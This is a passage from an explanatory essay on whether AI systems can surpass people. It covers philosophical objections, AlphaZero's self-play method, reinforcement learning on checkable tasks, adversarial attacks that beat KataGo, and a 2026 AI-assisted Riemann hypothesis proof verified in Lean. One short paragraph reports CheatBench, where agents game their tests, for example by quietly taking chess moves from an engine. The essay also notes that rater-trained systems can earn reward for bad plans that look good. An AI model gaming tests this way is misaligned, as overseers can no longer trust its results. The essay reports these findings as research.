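2. Gödel showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers, G, that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G.
3. If F did contain a proof of G, one could check that proof inside F and so derive the negation of G as well. F would then be inconsistent.
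4. So if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is therefore true.
5. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and so knows that G is true.
6. The mathematician therefore knows something that the program can't prove. The same reasoning works for any program, so no program captures what the mathematician can do.

Critics accept Gödel's theorem but reject the step in which the mathematician claims to know that G is true. The reasoning shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, which F can also prove. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Since F is assumed to contain everything the mathematician can prove, this means knowing that one's own mathematical reasoning will never lead to a contradiction.

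People are not in a position to know that. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms that seemed obvious. In 1902, while the second volume of Frege's work was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the axioms led to a contradiction. Mathematicians have good reason to trust the axioms they use now, but a program could also assume that those axioms are consistent, and it would then derive G as easily as a person does. With that assumption added, the program would have a new Gödel statement, and so would a person who reasoned the same way.

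Defenders can apply the argument to ideal mathematicians instead of real ones. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) explicitly assumes that the ideal reasoner never accepts a false statement of the relevant kind, or is at least entitled to trust each formal system in question. Under that assumption the argument succeeds, but it is then about someone who doesn't exist. A real mathematician, who makes mistakes, could still be equivalent to a program that makes mistakes. Alan Turing made much the same point in a 1947 lecture: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

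The argument is also less relevant to whether machines can surpass people than it seems. Even if an ideal mathematician could recognize some truths that no program could, programs might still solve far more of the problems that mathematicians actually work on. For the argument to bear on performance, Lucas or Penrose would need a class of problems that people reliably solve and programs reliably don't, and Gödel's construction doesn't supply one.

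### The argument that learning would take too long

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2023) makes the most technical of these arguments. It claims to prove that creating a system with humanlike cognition is intractable. In computer science, a problem is tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to complete in practice.

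Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates the theorem and then attacks it. It concerns a task called AI-by-Learning. An engineer can draw as many examples as needed from a distribution D, where each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. From these the engineer must find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies:

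Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s is the set of behaviors that would pass as human in that situation. The fraction is the probability that a behavior chosen at random would pass, and ε is a small margin above it. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies would pass as human, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to succeed slightly more often. The engineer's method doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt.

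The proof that AI-by-Learning is intractable uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already considered intractable. The task in Perfect-vs-Chance is to determine, from a supply of data with yes-or-no answers, whether some short program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could find out which by running it on the data and checking whether the resulting program beat the coin toss. So if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, AI-by-Learning has none either.

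Guerzhoy objects that the meaning of D changes partway through the paper. The paper introduces D as a distribution of human behavior, but in the proof D can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. The proof therefore shows that *some* data, such as the output of a good cryptographic function, are too hard to learn from, which computer scientists have known for decades. Human behavior is much more regular than that, since a person playing chess, for instance, makes legal moves.

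The same proof would show that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labeled collection, which a neural network did well in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. The proof must therefore be flawed, or van Rooij and colleagues must be misinterpreting it. Neerlandistiek (2024), summarizing a talk by van Rooij, gives a more careful version, in which learning a model of human cognition is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Guerzhoy could accept that, since successful machine learning depends on such assumptions. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a structure suited to images.

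To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behavior in exact mathematical terms and show that it is hard to learn even for methods that suit it. One might argue that it is hard to learn because people can follow any algorithm, including ones that nobody could work out from their results alone. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper to do this, and that learning may get easier if the data include the written steps. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning from human data can't produce an AGI.

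The theorem's standard for success is so low that current chatbots seem to meet it, since their replies pass as human far more often than random strings of words would. No single system can refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with size, but the success of chatbots makes the informal conclusion hard to believe. A repaired theorem would still be about imitating people, and a program can outperform people without imitating them, as when it wins at chess with moves that no person would play.

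### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He thinks that there are many kinds of intelligence and that each species has its own mixture, rather than a place on the ladder people tend to picture, with mice near the bottom, chimpanzees higher up and geniuses at the top. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do. Kelly also expects trade-offs, as in any engineering, so that a mind built to do everything would do each thing less well than a specialized one.

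Chollet made a related argument the same year in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, two years before defining intelligence as efficient learning. Chollet held that intelligence works only in a body and setting that fit it. For example, a human brain placed in an octopus's body on the sea floor might not survive more than a few days. Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats any other on average over all possible problems.

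But most possible problems are random noise that nobody needs to solve. Guerzhoy's point about human behavior also applies to real problems, which have structure that some methods exploit much better than others. The octopus example shows that a mind needs a suitable setting, but a model that learns from human writing and works with human software has a setting quite like an office worker's. Chollet himself later proposed comparing machines with people on human tasks, which requires no universal scale.

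A machine can also be better than people without a common scale if it is better in every respect that anyone cares about. Suppose that a machine scores 90 in mathematics, 90 in writing and 40 in dealing with people, and that the best human scores are 60, 60 and 70. With equal weights, the machine is ahead by 220 to 190. If dealing with people counts more than twice as much as each other ability, the humans are ahead. Kelly's point is that neither weighting is wrong. But if the machine's score for dealing with people rises to 75, it is ahead on any weighting.

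Kelly's trade-offs are real and might prevent that, but they apply to designs with the same resources. Biology limits a brain's size and energy supply, whereas a company can build a bigger computer, or let a general system run a chess program when needed.

Part of the disagreement is about words. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers dispute both "intelligence" and "generality", so a definition that combines them inherits both disputes. The philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues think the question is clear enough to settle, and argue that language models already have human-level intelligence, in an article that Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) opened for discussion. Salvaggio (2026), who disagrees with their standard, describes it in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models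 Can Do Without Thought* as the one people apply to each other, which requires breadth and depth across many fields but not perfection. A model can meet that standard with large gaps in its abilities, as people do, so meeting it doesn't show that the model surpasses people in every respect.

Feser (2026) argues that calculators and chess programs only mimic intelligence and shouldn't be called intelligent. On this view, a definition of intelligence that includes them is too broad, like a definition of gold that includes pyrite. The objection could matter a great deal for whether machines understand anything, but it matters much less for whether they outperform people, because a program can beat a person at chess whether or not it is intelligent.

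Test results can't refute a claim about what a word means, but they can make the claim matter less. Kelly's objection is strong while a system's abilities are as uneven as GPT-5's were. It would be much weaker if one system beat the best people at every task a skeptic named. A persistent trade-off, in which developers could improve one ability only by giving up another, would support Kelly. Chollet does not treat the lack of a universal scale as a reason to stop pursuing AGI. In January 2025 he and Mike Knoop announced Ndea, a company that aims to build it.

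### Whether surpassing people would change much quickly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept much of what the optimists say. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast the models improve.

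Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by whether someone takes AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles between an ability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, for instance when they predict a century of progress within a few years. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down because they too expect nothing else to stand in its way. Other people take only the obstacles seriously and treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously, which is the "missing quadrant" of their title.

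Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, four to discover and eight to test and approve. If AI makes discovery 100 times as fast, the total falls only to about eight years and two weeks, and no further speedup in discovery could bring it below eight years. They go on to ask whether testing could also be faster, for example by running some of it on computers or redesigning the regulators.

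People who expect faster change reply that a sufficiently capable AI would remove the obstacles itself. It might design better trials, or give companies that stop waiting for human approval such an advantage that the others have to follow. The strength of this reply depends on why a step is slow. Intelligence could help a great deal when a form sits on a desk for six months, but a trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes about five years unless an earlier measurement can stand in for survival. Bostrom's fast mind would also have to wait for experiments to finish.

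The disagreement extends to AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the prospect that AI will automate it, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that are easy to check and its results on open-ended ones. In their first tests, agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. The team plans to repeat the tests with better models, and would have to revise this part of their view if reviewers began to accept such papers regularly. Their broader claim would be weakened if drug approvals, construction and public services sped up roughly in step with improvements in the models, and supported if abilities kept rising for years while those activities barely sped up.

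Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted their emphasis since April 2025, when they set out an earlier version of the position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and contrasted their view with treating AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Their 2026 essay with Bommasani keeps the claim that people and organizations change slowly. It puts more weight on how much institutions will have to change, and lists measuring self-improving AI as the first item on a research agenda.

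## How a system can become better than the people who built it

People write an AI system's program, choose its training data and decide what counts as a good answer, but their skill sets no obvious limit on a system that can also learn from the results of its own actions. A limit is a reasonable worry for a system that only copies people. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues accept in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that expert examples may limit a system that learns from them. The clearest case of a system learning from its own results is a series of game-playing programs that DeepMind built between 2015 and 2018.

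### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. The first AlphaGo began by copying people. Google DeepMind says it showed the program thousands of expert games, then had it play thousands more against different versions of itself. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. People still remember that match for Lee's win in the fourth game, according to The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026). Another version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

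AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published later that year, used no human games. It started with the rules and played at random. It learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong. Only the method was general, though. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that learned chess couldn't play Go.

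### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, called the prior, which is roughly a guess at which moves are worth considering. The other is the value, a number from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win) that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is.

The program then uses the network to search ahead. It follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't examined yet. It runs the network on that position and adds the resulting value to the record of every move that led there. In training it does this 800 times before each move it plays. At every step along a line, it follows the move *a* with the highest total of

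Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a. The rest is the exploration term, in which P(a) is the network's prior for the move, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, ΣN is the total number of tries across all moves, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. The exploration term is large for moves with a high prior that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the average value eventually matters most.

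Suppose there are three possible moves, c is 1, and the search has made 16 tries:

| Move | Prior P | Tries N | Average value Q | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The network initially ranked A highest, so the search began there. But B has led to better positions, so the search now follows B. If the next position it reaches has a value of 0.60, B's average rises to 0.35. Move C looks bad, but after 144 total tries its exploration term has grown to 0.60, which is enough that the search tries it a second time. If the averages hold steady, then after 200 tries the search has followed A 30 times, B 168 times and C twice. In a serious game the program plays the move with the most tries, which is B.

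AlphaZero averages many of its network's estimates, partly because their errors tend to cancel out. Older chess engines instead evaluate the current position by the value of the single best line of play, so any large error in that value carries over.

### How the search trains the network

The 200 tries in the example give the moves shares of 15%, 84% and 1%. These are better advice than the network's own 60%, 30% and 10%, because they take into account what happens next. So the program trains the network to produce the search's shares directly. It also trains the value output on the final result of the game. For each position, training tries to reduce

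(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × ln p(a)

where z is the actual result, v the value the network predicted, π(a) the search's share for a move and p(a) the network's prior. (A further term keeps the network's adjustable numbers small.) If the network predicted 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first part is 0.81. The second part is 1.11 in the example, and it would fall to 0.48 if the network matched the search exactly.

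The next search starts from the improved network, so it wastes fewer tries and looks further ahead along the lines of play that matter. The way it divides its tries among the moves improves again, and the network learns from that. In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,400 a second, on thousands of specialized chips.

No one needs to know what a good move is for this loop to work. The rules determine who won, and a programmer who plays Go badly can still write code that counts the score. The builders contributed a great deal, including the learning method and a network suited to a grid, but the system doesn't use their own skill at the game.

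Silver and colleagues tested how much this mattered by training a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves in human games. It became better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training.

Self-play led to many of the ideas that people have had. AlphaGo Zero found standard corner sequences that professionals use and later favored variations that nobody had known. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts inside the network, which had been trained without human games. But one of the first things a human beginner learns in Go is the "ladder", a long chase that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned it only late in training.

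### What an Elo rating means

Researchers usually compare game programs by Elo rating, a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. The difference between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the stronger player's lead in points. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%. After a game, each rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which rates Go-playing models this way, sets K at 32. With that value, a player with a 200-point lead would gain about 8 points for winning and lose about 24 for losing.

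DeepMind's ratings predicted its match results quite well. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master and 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. AlphaGo Zero's lead over Master gave it an expected score of 87%, and it won 89 of their 100 games. Without looking ahead through possible moves, its network had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the version that beat Fan Hui. Most of the program's advantage over people therefore came from combining the network with looking ahead.

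The fullest results for AlphaZero are in Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), *AlphaZero*. AlphaZero won 61% of its games of Go against AlphaGo Zero and 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In chess it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing 839. Its score was about 57%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 50 Elo points. Draws are so common in chess at this level that even a clearly better player gains only a small Elo lead. All these opponents were programs, but the best chess engines had been stronger than any person for years.

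AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, against roughly 60 million for Stockfish. This shows that a program can surpass people, and other programs, by choosing better what to examine. AlphaZero didn't necessarily use less computing power, because the two ran on different kinds of hardware. Bostrom's distinction between faster and better thinking is hard to apply here, since AlphaZero still examined far more positions than any grandmaster could.

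### Language models and checkable tasks

A language model starts out more like the first AlphaGo than like AlphaZero, because developers first train it to predict human text. Many developers then use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can easily and reliably mark right or wrong. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem several times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely.

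Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average score is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training pushes the model toward each correct attempt with a strength of 0.75 and away from each wrong one with a strength of 0.25. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. The marker can be a set of tests for software or, for a proof, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its language.

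The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The company gave the model no worked examples of reasoning to copy at this stage, and the model's average score on an American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

The marking program serves the same purpose as the rules of Go do for AlphaZero, but a language model has nothing quite like AlphaZero's opponent, which in self-play is always about as strong as the learner. The model instead needs a supply of problems at the right level, because when all eight attempts at a problem fail, there is no better attempt to learn from. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has less than a 1% chance of solving it at least once in eight.

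It is unclear how much this training adds new abilities rather than making rare successes common. Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that models without it could solve as many problems as models with it, or more, when both had many attempts. This may limit the training less than it seems to. AlphaZero's search also finds good moves that the network had rated as unlikely. Training makes those moves likely, and the next search starts from there. Language models have also solved open problems in mathematics, for which there was no human solution to copy.

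### When there is no cheap test

The method works much less well on open-ended tasks. In training, AlphaZero gets the result of a chess game within seconds, and it can play millions of games. Testing a business plan may take three years and produce only one result, which will depend partly on luck.

Developers can ask people to rate the plans instead, or train a second model to predict the ratings. This brings back part of the original worry, because the system now learns to produce what the raters approve of. It can still exceed them to some extent, since people can often recognize a better plan than they could write. But a plan earns no extra reward for strengths that no rater can see, and the system can earn extra reward for a bad plan that looks good.

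Even a test that is easy to score can reward the wrong thing. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures how AI agents game their tests, includes a task in which an agent must win a game of chess or Go from a favorable position. The agent might win by taking its moves from a chess engine, which the instructions don't explicitly forbid, but then the win wouldn't show how well the agent itself plays.

### Copying many people at once

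A system that only imitates people can still beat each of them, because it can imitate many of them at once. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to continue written records of chess games. The model sometimes played better than every player whose games it had learned from.

They explain this by the "temperature" at which the model picks its moves. At a high temperature, it picks each move about as often as the players did, including their mistakes. At a low one, it nearly always picks the most probable move. Suppose that in a certain position each player finds the right move 60% of the time and otherwise makes one of four mistakes, each 10% of the time. A model that imitates the players faithfully is also right 60% of the time, but one that always picks their most common move is right every time, much as a majority vote would be. This works only if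 people make different mistakes. If 60% of them make the same mistake, the model that picks the most common move will make it every time.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect skill denoising and adds two others. Skill selection means drawing on the right expert for each question, so that a model might give a doctor's answer about a rash and a plumber's answer about a leak. Skill generalization means combining what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could. The paper studied these effects with simulated experts, but people have done something similar by hand. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers had found that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while a separate group had linked high blood viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Swanson suggested fish oil as a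 treatment, which no paper in either group had done.

A model trained on most of what people have published can draw on many such pairs. But it can also make many false connections, and imitation alone can't separate these from the true ones, so it needs some way to test the results. AlphaGo Zero beat the network trained on human games, which suggests that copying even many good players leaves a lot of room for improvement.

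### Blind spots in strong Go programs

Go also provides the best evidence against taking these programs' superiority for granted. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. These opponents won more than 97% of their games, even when KataGo ran at settings that make it stronger than any professional. They won by causing KataGo to blunder, and were weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat them.

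People could copy the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without further help from a computer, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*.

Patching the weakness has been hard. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses: training on examples of the weakness, repeated rounds of attack and defense, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents. One defended program never lost to the original attacker, but after further training that attacker won 92% of its games against the program. Repeated rounds of attack and defense did make new attacks harder when the program had more time to search.

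Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the problem. If a program practices only against copies of itself, and the copies all misjudge the same kind of position, then no opponent exploits the mistake. AlphaZero's method needs no human knowledge, but it also means the program never trains against opponents that play very differently from itself.

A rating can hide such a weakness completely, because it averages over the opponents a program happens to meet. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary players and 3% against those who know its weakness. If one opponent in 1,000 knows it, the program still wins 98.9% of its games overall. If every opponent knows it, the program wins only 3%. Elo ratings also put players in a single order of strength, but no such order fits here, because an amateur beats the trained attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals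 who would beat the amateur.

Whether KataGo is superhuman therefore depends on how we define the task. It is far better than the best people at beating strong players who play normally, but it is no better at avoiding a certain kind of blunder that people can easily learn to spot. This weakness hardly matters in a board game, but it would matter a lot in a system that guards a bank's network, because attackers can choose situations that the system handles badly.

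### Whether people can follow what the machine found

Professional Go players now train with these programs, and their games have changed. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how entangled the positions in professional games were from 1980 to 2026. Their measure is high when a single move could affect many unsettled parts of the board at once. It was fairly steady through 2007, then rose to a peak in 2016–2019 and settled above its pre-2008 level.

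The peak is consistent with people having learned from AlphaGo and its successors. AlphaGo can't have caused the earlier rise, but that rise came at about the time weaker search programs began to improve. Players still make more errors as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. So professionals may have learned to enter such positions without learning to handle them as well as the programs do.

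In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people specific concepts found in AlphaZero. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They kept the concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than they fitted grandmasters' games.

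Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took a three-stage test. Each solved chess puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions without any explanation in words, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero would play.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
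| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first put it where the opponent could chase it away with a pawn, then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The seemingly wasted move drew the pawn forward, which weakened the defenses around the opponent's king. This made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing it.

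Four people are too few to settle much, and Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance. The first set may also have taught the players only to expect strange moves, and a comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped rule that out. But the scores may understate what the players understood. Schut and colleagues report in their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, that in the final stage players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

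The results make it likely that people can learn some of what AlphaZero found, at least if they are among the best players in the world and somebody picks out the right examples. The results don't show how much people could learn. The filter that required a weaker AlphaZero to learn each concept from examples removed 97.6% of the candidates before any grandmaster saw a puzzle. Many of those were probably useless or already familiar, but some may have been too hard to teach this way.

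## Mathematical problems that people had not solved

Chess programs beat people at something people can also do, but an open problem in mathematics is a harder test because the best people in the field have worked on it and nobody has solved it. Leaked answers and unreliable performance complicate other comparisons between AI and people, but they matter less here.

AI systems began to pass this test regularly in 2026. They solved hundreds of long-standing problems between September and late November, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. The most famous of these is the Riemann hypothesis.

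### What the Riemann hypothesis says

A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7. Primes get rarer among larger numbers, and no simple rule gives the next one. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to a given number. For 1 million, it gives about 78,627, while the true count is 78,498, as Datta (2026) notes in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*.

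If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate always stays small. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that it would be less than √x × ln(x) / (8π) for any number x of at least 2,657. For 1 million, that limit is about 550, and the actual error is 129. For 1 trillion, the limit is about 1.1 million, and there are 37.6 billion primes below that number.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function:

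ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

When s is 2, the sum is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler had shown that multiplying the factors 1 / (1 − 1/p^s) for every prime p gives the same value. The primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 give 4/3 × 9/8 × 25/24 × 49/48, or about 1.595, and further primes bring the product closer to 1.645. So the function contains information about the primes.

Riemann let s be a complex number, which is a point on a plane. Its horizontal coordinate is called the real part. He also extended the function to points where the sum doesn't settle on a value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other points have a real part of 1/2, so they lie on one vertical line.

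Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. When x becomes a million times larger, a wave from a zero on the line grows roughly a thousandfold, while one from a zero with real part 0.9 would grow about 250,000-fold. Computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros and found all of them on the line, but one exception further up would have refuted the hypothesis.

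The generalized Riemann hypothesis extends the same claim to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these functions to count the primes in particular groups, such as the primes that end in 7.

### Alpöge's part and Claude's

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to settle the Riemann hypothesis. It failed but produced a new result about the zeta function, which Anthropic describes as an unintended byproduct. On October 6, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In this weaker version, the function's zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur.

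Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, began his own attempt in earnest the same day, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He started from a proof that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov worked with finite number systems, in which arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. A close relative of the Riemann hypothesis holds in these systems, and proving it amounts to proving a limit on how many solutions an equation can have.

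Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions. The method uses derivatives, from calculus, to detect the repeated zeros. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so nobody knew how to use the method on the original hypothesis.

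Alpöge says he found a substitute for the derivatives, a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) quotes his note, where he says that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The main breakthrough came on November 15, the generalized result came a day later, and Alpöge published on November 20. He admits he hasn't mastered the parts Claude worked out, and warns that his account of them, which relies on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

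The only source for this division of credit is one person, who works for the company that makes Claude. He published his account the day after the company's shares began trading. Computer checks can show that the proof is correct, but not who contributed which ideas.

The proof shows what a very good number theorist and a very good model could do together, but it is hard to say what either would have done alone. Someone who knew less might never have pointed Claude toward Stepanov's method. But Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the problem, told AFP that he didn't think any human had been close to finding the argument, according to NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece* (2026). Only a month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might solve the problem by 2050, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports.

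### What Lean checks and what people must check

Alpöge didn't publish a proof that people could read. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant, which works roughly like this:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's language, using definitions from a library such as Mathlib, which mathematicians maintain together.
2. The author, whether a person or an AI, writes a proof in the same language. Every step has to follow from a definition, an axiom or a theorem that Lean has already accepted.
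3. A small program called the kernel tests each step against the rules of logic. It rejects any gap, however obvious the missing step might seem to a mathematician.
4. Lean lists the axioms on which the theorem ultimately depends. If the author left a step unfinished, it appears here as an extra assumption.
5. Other checkers, which programmers have written separately, repeat the test. An error in one program is unlikely to occur in all of them.

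The last step matters because kernels can have bugs. In the summer of 2026, a kernel bug briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026).

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis the day after its release. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled all 175,187 files without error and found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, did so in just over three. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

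None of this would help if the theorem at the top of the file were misstated. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone left out the word "positive" when typing it into Lean, the statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI could then correctly disprove the typed statement, even though the real theorem is true. Checkers recently found misstatements or nonstandard assumptions in some Lean proofs that OpenAI had published, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*.

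The Riemann hypothesis was fairly safe from this problem because people had written the formal statement before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the statement: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Excluding 1 is harmless because the zeta function has no value there, but the exclusion is needed because a function in Lean must return something for every input. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches this statement.

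Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein also confirms a shorter version of about 76,000 lines that appeared on November 25. At 50 lines a page, the original would fill almost 350,000 pages. The shorter version would fill about 1,500, which a determined specialist could at least read.

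The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Its president says it drew up the prize rules "in a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

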